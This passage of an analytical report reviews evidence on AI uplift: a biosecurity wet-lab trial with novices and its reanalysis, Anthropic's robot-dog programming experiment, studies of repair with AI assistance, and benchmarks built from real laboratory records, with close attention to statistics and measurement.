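Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the main outcome. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

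| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Each group was small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than three-quarters of repeated random samples from the data.

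The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated novices. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling and the medians for all 77 forecasters imply a factor of 2.25. All three ratios fall within the trial's interval for the ratio, but the corresponding gains in percentage points all exceed the trial's upper limit of 7. The trial therefore gives good reason to reject the forecast that about a quarter of novices with AI would succeed, but it leaves open whether AI doubles a low success rate.

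Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. They were also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused disease outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

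They also predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be unlikely to distinguish either figure from the internet group's 6.6%.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with partial training knows what to ask a model and can recognise some of its mistakes, so they may benefit from a new model well before a complete beginner does. If developers wait for evidence that models help novices before strengthening their safeguards, they may act too late. The critics also point to the 2001 anthrax letters, which American investigators attributed to a government biodefence scientist.

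One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has about 300 million people without a doctorate in biology and perhaps 200,000 with one. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass harm, that would be 300 novices and 0.2 experts.

The numbers alone don't settle the matter, because the harm that AI adds also depends on how much it changes each person's chance of success:

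- added successes = people who would try × (chance with AI − chance without AI)

In a hypothetical example, if AI raised the 300 novices' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%, it would add 0.06 expected successes, the same number as raising the 0.2 experts' chance from 20% to 50%. A trial could detect the change among experts with a few dozen people per group, but would need tens of thousands per group to detect the change among novices. The argument from numbers may therefore be right about where the risk lies but still be a poor reason to run small trials with novices. The critics' argument about timing also still holds, because experts could provide an earlier warning even if novices accounted for more of the eventual risk.

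Participants' earlier experience of biology did not predict success in cell culture or alter the effect of AI. But they were all relatively inexperienced, so the trial provides little evidence about how experience changes uplift.

Righetti agrees that the $1.9 million trial directly addresses only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. He thinks it has some bearing on other threats, partly because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. He wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but expects them to be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and work that could be misused needs closer supervision.

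Experts differ from one another far more than novices do, which makes small groups hard to compare. One proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, so that each person's two results can be compared. This could work well for short tasks, but in troubleshooting, an expert who learns from the AI how to diagnose a fault in the first task will still know how in the second. The researchers would also need two tasks whose faults were equally hard to find.

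Active Site has said it will repeat its trial as models improve, and that the method could extend to other groups, such as PhD students. No results from a repeat had appeared by early December 2026. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the 2025 trial's finding of no significant improvement in novices' laboratory work. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and their developers have replaced them several times.

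## What the trial's chat transcripts showed

The trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks can help explain why the 2025 models didn't help more. Novices may have lacked the hands-on skill to carry out good advice, in which case a better model would change little. Or the advice may have been wrong, in which case uplift could grow as models improve. The success rates fit either explanation.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that tries to separate the two. They reconstructed participants' timelines, read their conversations with the models, and checked the notebooks to see what people had used at the bench.

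Hong and colleagues thank two members of the reanalysis team, Jon Sanders for help with the trial and Nelly Mak for feedback on their manuscript. Nine days before the reanalysis came out, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the lab, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. So at least one member of the team already doubted the hands-on explanation. The counts below come from the trial's own records, but how much they indicate about future uplift is a matter of interpretation.

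### A choice that needed no laboratory skill

The recount concerns the second core task, the only one of the five on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from 17 labelled items and decide on a suitable method, all of which they could do at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step because everything afterwards depended on it, they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

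In the original scoring, participants passed one step by requesting any materials and another by requesting the correct ones. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 56 of those passed the second step. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task. It therefore looked as though the other 44 had known what to use but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several items, including the correct ones. Someone who couldn't decide which items were right could still pass by requesting a handful. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The original coding measured whether people had requested the right materials, which is a reasonable sign of progress but doesn't show that they knew which ones to use.

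Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt before they gave up or ran out of time.

| Stage | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 (requested) | 33 (used) |
| Also used a suitable method | Not scored | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (up to 41%) |

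Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong materials, including the four whom the original coding had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right materials but used an unsuitable method. In total, 31 people made a last attempt that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out.

### How much of the failure was at the bench

In the recount, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials but never completed the task appear to have failed at the choice of materials or method, and 17 at the bench. The original coding had placed 44 of the failures at the bench.

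Hands-on skill mattered too, and neither it nor the choice of materials explains the low success rate by itself. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 (48%) made a workable choice, and 41% of those 29 then succeeded at the bench, so the two steps were about equally hard to pass. Perfect bench work would have raised the number of successes to 29, and perfect choices would have raised it to about 25, assuming the same 41% success rate at the bench.

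The second of these estimates is also the more optimistic one. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, which is why they say that the hands-on success rate could be "as high as 41%". People who work out the right materials may well be more careful or more persistent in the laboratory too. If s is the share of the other 31 who would have succeeded after a correct choice, then:

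- success rate of the AI group = (12 + 31 × s) ÷ 77

The internet group's success rate on this task was 18%, or 14 of 76. The table compares it with the AI group's rate for several values of s.

| Bench success among the 31 (s) | AI group's success rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.06 |
| 21% | 24% | 1.30 |
| 41% | 32% | 1.75 |

Three more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The result in the last row would have been statistically significant on the trial's own one-sided test (P of about 0.04), so wrong choices could have hidden a considerable uplift on this task. The data don't determine s, so we can't tell whether they did.

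The 41% is imprecise. With 29 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. It is also the share of people who succeeded at least once, and participants could try as often as they liked. If each person had made two independent attempts with the right materials and method, a 23% chance of success per attempt would have given a rate of about 41%.

Using the last attempt can also misclassify people. Someone could have started with the right materials, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the materials and switched. The recount would treat this as a failure of choice, although the original problem was manual. If five of the 31 had done this, the hands-on success rate would fall to 12 of 34, or 35%. The recount could also err in the other direction, because someone who found the right combination in the last week may have had no time to practise with it. The last attempt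 is still a much better guide than the request, but a full history of each person's attempts would be better still.

### From a wrong choice to wrong advice

A notebook entry shows that a participant used the wrong materials but not why. The participant may have given the model all the necessary information and received a wrong answer, and this is where a better model would help most. The participant may have left out something essential, in which case a better model would help if it responded with a question about the missing information. Or the participant may have misunderstood or distrusted a correct answer, or never asked, in which case a better model might make no difference.

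The transcripts support the first explanation for at least some participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including several consequential mistakes, as Hong and colleagues had also reported for this task. Participants had more success getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, the task on which the AI group had its clearest lead. Cell culture relies heavily on manual technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If lack of tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, AI should have helped least with cell culture and most with a choice that people could make at a computer. The trial's results suggest the opposite, although the cell culture difference was not statistically significant in the full group.

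Still, not all 31 unworkable attempts necessarily followed wrong advice. The counts also cover only the AI group, and the effect of the advice depends on what people would have chosen without it. If half of the internet group also chose wrongly, the models didn't help with the choice, but they didn't make it worse. If only a quarter did, the models may have misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. The two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates under the original coding, but that coding was too lenient to distinguish these cases.

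Errors in the other tasks could also matter, but they would not explain why so few people without AI succeeded. Active Site attributes the low success rates in both groups to the difficulty of the tasks, the short schedule and participants' lack of laboratory experience.

### Why people didn't correct the choice

Participants could try again after a wrong choice, and anyone who produced a sample could send it for analysis and get the result within 24 hours. Yet 31 people used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt.

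A failed result is hard to interpret when either the plan or the handling could be at fault. A novice who has just learned to use the equipment may reasonably suspect their own technique and repeat the work more carefully with the same wrong materials. The owner of the faulty thermometer could similarly keep replacing wires while the program read the wrong input. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise an incorrect answer or know what to ask next. An expert who saw the same result might check the choice of materials first.

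A model that had given bad advice could still help here if the participant described the failure and the model reconsidered its recommendation. It could also make things worse by sticking to that recommendation and suggesting one change in technique after another. The recount doesn't show how often either happened, because it records only whether participants had reached a workable choice by the end. That is closer to measuring recovery than the original coding was, but it counts a participant who chose correctly on the first day the same as one who found the mistake after three failures.

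### Newer models and old prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of newer ones. They found that accuracy rose over the period and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. An illustration in their post shows a 2025 model recommending the wrong materials and method, and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. The mid-2025 models were also much less reliable when prompts were poor. The team infers from this that a future trial could find greater uplift.

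The finding about prompts may matter more to novices than the rise in accuracy. Two models could perform equally well on a carefully written question and very differently on "which of these should I use?" If newer models lose less accuracy when a question is poorly worded, novices could gain more than a benchmark written by experts would indicate. But no model can recover a fact that the prompt neither states nor implies. The most useful reply may then be a question, but a test that grades only the recommendation would count it as no answer.

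Researchers can test this by giving a newer model the message that a participant wrote and grading its reply. This is far cheaper than running another eight-week trial, and it keeps the novice's own wording. Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed something similar after their pilot. The method works especially well for choices with a known right answer, because graders don't have to judge whether a plausible suggestion would have worked.

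Such a test needs a fair baseline, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly half the time, at random. If researchers collect only the prompts it got wrong and run the same model on them again, its score will rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the old and new models several times each on the same prompts.

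Even with a fair baseline, the replay covers only one reply, because the participant's next message responded to what the old model had said. A different reply could have led them to upload a file, ask for an explanation or go straight to the bench. If the researchers replay a later message and leave the old model's mistakes in the conversation, the new model has to overcome errors it might never have made, but if they remove the mistakes, the participant's message may no longer make sense.

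The person also has to act on the advice. In the formula for combined accuracy used earlier for Scale Labs' study, a replay measures m, the model's accuracy alone, but not k, the share of the model's right answers that the person uses. If m rises from 40% to 90%, k stays at 50%, and people never correct a wrong answer, their share of right choices rises from 20% to 45%, half the model's gain. A clearer explanation might also raise k. But by the end of the trial, participants had become less convinced that AI was helping them, and people who have received several wrong answers may ignore a right one.

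*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of AI agents playing games, suggests that a better reply may not lead to a better outcome. The researchers went back to points where a model had made costly errors and sampled new replies to the recorded request. Adding a note that stated the fact the model had missed made it more likely to take the same next step as a successful player, but advising it to check its evidence did not. When they gave the model a broader package of help, including such notes, across 975 complete plays, its mean score was 19.19, compared with 18.84 without the package. The difference of 0.35 had a standard error of 0.67, so the researchers could not detect a gain. The study is only a parallel to the trial, because no people took part and the package differed from the single notes. But it shows why researchers need to measure the whole task even after they have fixed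 a particular mistake.

A replay is therefore most informative when the newer model still gets the answer wrong, because the obstacle clearly remains. A right answer shows only that the model could have removed the obstacle for someone who asked in that way and followed the advice. The possible effect on the trial's main result is also smaller than the recount might suggest. In the most favourable row of the table above, correct choices would roughly double the AI group's success at the second core task. If completions of the whole core sequence doubled too, about eight of the 77 people in that group would finish instead of four, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. In a trial of the same size, that difference would still not be significant.

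## Programming a robot dog with and without AI

Participants in the laboratory trial could work for days before learning that they had chosen the wrong materials. People programming a machine usually find out within seconds that something has failed, so they can make and test many fixes in a day. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when two teams of the company's staff tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball.

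Eight researchers and engineers took part. None had extensive experience with robots. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet. Each team had its own robot, a Unitree Go2 (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*).

In the first phase, the teams drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its video camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball and back. In the third, they had to write a program that would make the robot find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

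The phases contained eight tasks. The Claude team completed seven and the internet team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Only the Claude team got its robot to detect the ball. By the end of the day, that robot could walk to the ball and move it around, but neither team's robot could bring it back by itself.

### Connecting to an unfamiliar machine

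The teams differed most in how quickly they connected to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The internet team believed a false claim and gave up too early on the easiest method. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team also had trouble with the lidar, and while the rest of the team moved on to the third phase, one member kept working on it and succeeded only near the end of the day.

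Unlike in the laboratory trial, the wrong advice here came from web pages, and the Claude team avoided it. Claude may have had enough information about the robot to identify the false claims, or it may have made each method so quick to try that a false claim did little harm. Anthropic's account doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters for other machines because faster testing would also help with a poorly documented one, whereas information about this robot would not.

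A check that Anthropic made before the experiment favours the second explanation. In a follow-up, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. The internet team got stuck there too, but the team working with Claude got past it. In Scale Labs' study, by contrast, novices with AI often scored lower than a model alone. The difference may be that the Claude team could test suggestions on the robot, though a single team is weak evidence.

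The hint probably reduced the measured gap between the teams' times, which depends partly on how long the organisers waited before helping. Ilie and colleagues report that the internet team took 361 minutes and the Claude team 181 on the four programming tasks that both finished, a ratio of 2.0. If the organisers had waited another hour and the internet team had stayed stuck, the ratio would have been 2.3.

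### Side quests and flipped coordinates

Once it had a video connection, the internet team wrote its steering program faster than the Claude team did. But its program showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the Claude team's showed live video and was much easier to use.

The internet team was also quicker to work out how to track the robot's position. The Claude team had nearly solved this problem in about the same time, but its coordinates were flipped. It switched to another member's different approach instead of correcting them, and when that didn't work, it went back and fixed the original error.

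AI help may encourage this kind of mistake, because when a model can write a new program in minutes, starting again can seem as quick as finding even a small fault. The Claude team wrote 10,309 lines of code, about nine times as many as the internet team, and Anthropic considers some of it a distraction. Its members mostly worked in parallel, each with their own Claude. One built a controller that accepted instructions in ordinary language to walk or do push-ups, which the task didn't require. Anthropic points out that side projects like this can lead to useful discoveries when nobody is racing.

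Other mistakes show why a program needs testing where people will use it. The Claude team trained its detector to recognise green balls because its ball was green. The detector worked until someone put the ball on the green artificial grass that marked the starting point. Earlier, the team had told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught the robot just in time.

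Participants on both teams guessed that the internet team would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library. They never took one, but the guess raises a reasonable worry about troubleshooting, since people who don't understand a program have to rely on the AI again when the program breaks.

### Confusion and questions on the recordings

Anthropic recorded both teams and had Claude write a program that counted words associated with emotion or confusion. The internet team expressed confusion at twice the rate of the Claude team and asked 44% more questions.

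The count includes only questions people asked aloud. The Claude team could also ask Claude, so the 44% may partly reflect whom people asked rather than how much they needed to know. Anthropic suggests that the internet team may have been more engaged with one another. That team's confusion is easier to explain, since it spent the whole morning without a connection, but the recordings can't show whether confusion also slowed it down.

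Anthropic also reports that the internet team expressed more negative emotion, with a P value of 0.0017. Its statistical test can't give a value below about 0.02 when comparing four people with four others, so the analysis must have used more data points than people, perhaps by counting stretches of the recording separately. Stretches from one team on one day are not independent, so the P value overstates the evidence.

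### Two teams on one day

Anthropic assigned individuals at random, but they worked in teams, so the experiment has one result with Claude and one without. Even if Claude made no difference, one team would probably have been faster, and half the time it would have been the Claude team. With three teams in each condition, all three Claude teams would beat the other three by luck only one time in 20.

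The Claude team was faster in the first phase without using Claude, because by luck it got the robot's standalone controller while the internet team had to download a phone app. Much of the gap in the second phase came from a single decision by the internet team to reject the easiest connection method. Another internet team might have tried that method first and saved much of the morning.

The participants were also unusual in that they all used Claude every day at work. Members of the internet team said it felt strange to lose it, and some felt that their coding skills were no longer as sharp. The experiment therefore compared regular Claude users with regular users who had just lost access to it. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn to use it and wouldn't miss it if they didn't have it.

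Anthropic makes Claude, chose the task and ran the day. The organisers knew which team had Claude when they decided to give the hint. The company looked for a task that would fill a day but not be so hard that uplift would be undetectable. That is sensible, but the resulting twofold difference is not an estimate for engineering work in general, and it is less useful than the account of how one team got stuck and the other didn't. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample but still concludes that the experiment "demonstrated substantial AI uplift in robotics".

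### Claude without the team

In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues reported three trials in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each switch to the next task.

| Tasks | Internet team | Claude team (Opus 4.1) | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
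| The same four plus detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |

Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way to reach the sensors, and much of its code worked on the first try. It chose an outdated method for detecting the ball but worked around the problem. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the Claude team.

Claude still couldn't make the robot bring the ball back. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but with poor control. People using the manufacturer's controller could bring the ball back after some practice. When they saw it roll off course, they related the error to their last command and adjusted the next one. Claude's program had to make the same corrections from the robot's sensor data. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, so the hardware was capable of it. Ilie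 and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do so too, given more time and supporting software.

The results depend heavily on what is measured. If Anthropic had recorded only whether the robot fetched the ball by itself, both teams and Opus 4.7 would have failed, and a reduction from six hours to ten minutes in the earlier work would have gone unnoticed.

No people attempted the tasks in the second experiment, so it can't measure uplift. It does show that someone without robotics experience could probably get through the programming by leaving Opus 4.7 to work. The model's ability affects a person's result more directly here than in a wet lab, because the model acts on its own answers. But people who interrupt the model or get sidetracked could lose some of that advantage, and only a new trial with people would show how much.

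The speed comparison also somewhat overstates the model's advantage. The human teams had to choose among several ways to connect, while the researcher who plugged in the laptop may have narrowed the choice for Opus 4.7. But the cable connection is unlikely to explain most of the 19-fold difference in speed between Opus 4.7 and the Claude team, especially as Opus 4.7 was at least ten times as fast on every task.

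### Circuits, printers and machines

There is otherwise little public evidence on whether AI helps people fix physical engineering faults. Researchers have tested AI on phone and network repair with simulated users, but few have compared how people repair real equipment with and without AI.

One controlled experiment did measure repairs, but its "AI" had no real information about the fault. In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), 45 students looked for and replaced faulty parts in a circuit that imitated a machine tool's door sensor.

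| Help available (15 people each) | Average time | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 s | 6.6 |
| Fault tree (a fixed order of checks) | 477 s | 8.2 |
| "AI" list of failure probabilities | 563 s | 8.1 |

The researchers made up the probabilities and arranged them so that anyone who followed the list would need eight checks. They also recruited the unaided group later. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about AI advice, but it suggests that consulting an aid has a downside when a check takes only about a minute. Rasmussen's technicians, who preferred quick measurements to careful reasoning, would probably have done well without an aid.

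Kwon, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *3DPFIX*, tested a tool that gave real advice. Thirteen people, most of them novices, diagnosed four failed 3D prints from photographs. They used their own online searches for two prints and the tool, an AI image classifier with a list of suggested fixes, for the other two. Nobody tried the participants' fixes on a printer, but an expert who didn't know which method they had used rated the fixes 5.53 out of 7 with the tool and 3.92 without it, a statistically significant difference. Participants felt the tool saved time, but they spent longer choosing a fix with it (500 seconds against 376, not a significant difference). The comparison favoured the tool because all four faults were among the five types it could recognise.

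Evidence on language models and real circuits comes mostly from students' chats. In *Chat Debugging*, Hu and Ash (2026) studied 17 conversations from a practical exam in which electronics students had 30 minutes to find and fix a planted fault. The models often named the true cause among their first suggestions, but one student who received it as the last of four possibilities kept suspecting the wiring and ran out of time.

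Almost all the models' factual errors came after they were given a photograph. In one case the circuit was correct, but the oscilloscope measuring it had the wrong settings. ChatGPT misread the student's photo, said it was "99% confident" that the student had used the wrong pins, and made more false statements after seeing a second photo. As with the red button at Los Alamos, the error led the user to look in the wrong place. Students chose whether to use AI, and Hu and Ash did not compare the results of those who did with those of classmates who worked without it, so the study can't show uplift.

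The same researchers also followed one student through several projects with GPT-4o (Ash and Hu, 2026, *WIP*). They found that software errors usually took one prompt to fix, while hardware faults took several rounds of testing and reporting back. One session ended without a repair because, although the model could suggest how to isolate the fault, the student had no spare cables or second computer to test with.

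Studies of working technicians tend not to measure whether AI helps them complete a repair. Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, found that ten aircraft technicians took an average of 18 seconds to find a procedure with an AI search tool. They estimated that their usual method took 6 minutes, or 15 when they were junior. But Jo had told them the procedure's official title, so they didn't have to diagnose anything. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 engineers building and running a real network gave a chatbot positive marks in 68.1% of their ratings. Those ratings don't measure how many faults the engineers fixed or how long they would have taken without the chatbot.

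People can also rate an AI favourably and get bad results with it. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), 18 people did tasks on a machine testbed with a language model whose guidance contained errors. Those who trusted the model more over-relied on it more often, checked its advice less and performed worse.

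## AI agents tested on records of real experiments and on live ones

Laboratories keep records of experiments that went wrong and of what people did next. In 2026, several companies began turning such records into benchmarks, which are much quicker to run than trials with people. The companies cut off the record at a point where somebody had to interpret a result or make a decision. They give an AI agent the evidence available at that point and ask it what happened or what to do next. A grader compares the answer with what the laboratory concluded or did.

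Suppose the owner of the faulty thermometer had kept a notebook. A test could show an AI agent the notebook up to the entry "0.7 volts at the sensor, nothing at the board" and hide the next entry, which records that the owner replaced the signal wire. The fault would be real, whereas many one-shot troubleshooting questions use invented ones. The agent would also have to pick out the useful readings from everything else in the notebook.

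### Reading raw results

On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine wet-lab tasks in which an agent interprets raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss. Researchers tend to publish their clearest image of a successful experiment, while someone troubleshooting usually has a worse image of a failed one.

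OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew the tasks from real experiments, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. The agent receives material such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies, but not the reference answer. It has to read the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

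Two of Astra's mistakes show what can go wrong at this stage. In one task, it correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. Anyone who acted on that answer would have carried the wrong sample into the next step and might not have found out until much later. In the other task, which was to count colonies, it missed some and counted blank spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

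A total can hide much larger errors than that. If a plate has 100 colonies and a model misses 10 but counts 22 blank spots as colonies, it reports 112, which is only 12% too high even though the model made 32 mistakes. If it counted only 10 blank spots, the total would be exactly right despite 20 mistakes.

OpenAI says that higher scores don't mean the models can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. This caution deserves some weight because OpenAI sells the models it tested and has a reason to present them well.

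### Choosing the next experiment

Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce tasks for AI developers, built a benchmark around decisions. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, describe 20 tasks taken from real records in drug discovery and genomics. (Their benchmark is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the older question set in Scale Labs' study.)

Each task stops where a laboratory made a decision. The agent gets the records that existed then, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice, and nobody tells it which records matter. It must choose a next step, which a grader checks against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Gamow reworked any task that proved trivially easy, and biologists verified every task.

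Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average (95% interval roughly 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (roughly 33% to 49%). The two are effectively tied, although Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 took 35. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%.

These averages don't reliably show whether an agent would have made the same choice as the laboratory, because most of the criteria test other things, such as saying what a measurement represents. The agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Opus 5.5 met 9% of the 70 criteria about experiment design, and Astra met 3%.

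In one task, the records showed that a compound produced an unusually strong early signal in cells that later died, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would test this but ranked it second.

To test whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge, Reilly and colleagues chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong. For each one, they gave Astra an extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had without stating the answer. For the compound, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra then made all five decisions correctly.

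| Decision | Score in the original run | Score with one added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which two experiments to run next | 20% | 75% |
| Whether a chromosome model holds up | 23% | 64% |
| Which gene transcripts to pursue | 50% | 82% |
| How to read a DNA pattern across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Which sample preparation to use | 35% | 40% |

As with replayed prompts, a fair comparison would need a fresh run without the hint, which Reilly and colleagues don't report. Astra also ran each hinted task only once. But luck is unlikely to explain all five successes. If Astra had a 20% chance of making each decision correctly, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 tries.

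The score only loosely reflects whether the decision was right. In the last row, Astra switched from the wrong preparation to the right one and gained only five points, though in a laboratory that switch would have mattered more than anything else in its answer.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it, which seems right for these five decisions. But the sentence about causes and bystanders gives the agent the principle it needed to apply. To write such a hint, or the "nudges" that Pencharz and colleagues proposed, a person must already understand the problem, and a novice with a failed experiment probably doesn't.

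Gamow's business also benefits from the finding that a model knows the biology but chooses badly, because it suggests demand for thousands of training tasks about choosing. That doesn't make the result wrong, but together with the reworking of easy tasks, it is a reason not to treat 40% as the rate at which agents get ordinary laboratory decisions right.

### Changing a protocol

Benchling sells software that scientists use to plan and record laboratory work, and says on its website that more than 1,300 biotechnology companies are customers. It can therefore see how the protocols scientists end up using differ from the published versions, which few AI developers can do. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) turned such differences into 149 tasks from 96 published protocols.

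The model receives the published protocol and a question written in the first person, as a scientist might ask it. It can search the web but doesn't see the modified version, and it gives one written answer. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years of experience reviewed each task, and the team kept only highly rated tasks.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, grades each criterion separately with 0, 1 or 2 points. Some criteria count for more than others:

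- score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of (weight × 2)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored an average of 59.2% (95% interval 56.8% to 61.5%), and the other eight scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. An answer can score close to 59% and still leave out something that would ruin the experiment. For example, in an invented task with three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer that earns full credit (2 points) on the first, nothing on the second and partial credit (1 point) on the third scores (6 + 0 + 1) ÷ 12, or 58%.

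Each model answered every question ten times, so Sivakumar and colleagues could also score only its best answer to each question. Opus 5's score rises to about 75% on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi K3 score the same on a single answer, but Kimi K3 scores higher on the best of ten because its answers vary more. Users would benefit from this variation only if they could recognise the best answer without the rubric that the benchmark uses to identify it.

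The paper supports a narrower description of the benchmark than Singhal gives in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, which presents it as a test of whether models can troubleshoot and optimise protocols "like expert scientists". Troubleshooting is the main purpose of only 29 of the 149 tasks, fewer than checking a plan (38) or interpreting a result (35). The team did not have experts attempt the tasks, so nobody knows whether 59.2% is above or below what a good scientist would score.

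The models were better at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion than at tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider most likely. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest this may explain the models' weaker results in troubleshooting. Singhal gives examples of answers that sound sensible but miss how experiments behave, such as one that treats a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't.

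Benchling also has a commercial interest. Singhal offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI, and *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Benchling is betting on AI agents for scientific work.

### What a frozen record leaves out

Records of real experiments have advantages over questions that experts make up. *LifeSciBench*, a paper by Liu, Ho and colleagues from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, for example, uses 750 tasks written by 173 scientists. As Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge, such tasks can be scientifically sound and still differ from the changes people make at work, where the available materials and instruments limit their choices. Private records are also unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

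The main weakness is that nobody carries out the checks the agent asks for. An agent that read the thermometer notebook might sensibly suggest measuring halfway along the signal wire, which in a real repair would produce a reading within seconds. But the owner never took that measurement, so the notebook doesn't contain the result. The grader can only judge whether the suggestion resembles what the owner did, which was to replace the wire.

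How much this matters depends on how long each check takes. Rasmussen's electronics technicians did well by making many quick measurements, so a test that rewarded only the best measurement would have undervalued them. Reilly and colleagues are concerned with experiments that each take weeks, so picking the right one first saves a lot of time. Even there, the agent never has to deal with a result it didn't expect.

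A second problem is that using the laboratory's decisions as the answer key can mark good choices as wrong. Suppose a laboratory made the best available choice in 70% of recorded cases. An agent that always made the best choice would score 70%, while one that copied the laboratory's decisions, including its mistakes, would score 100%. Similarly, if three experiments would answer a question equally well, a scientist who picked one of them at random would match the record a third of the time. Later results can show whether the laboratory's choice worked, but not what the alternatives would have produced.

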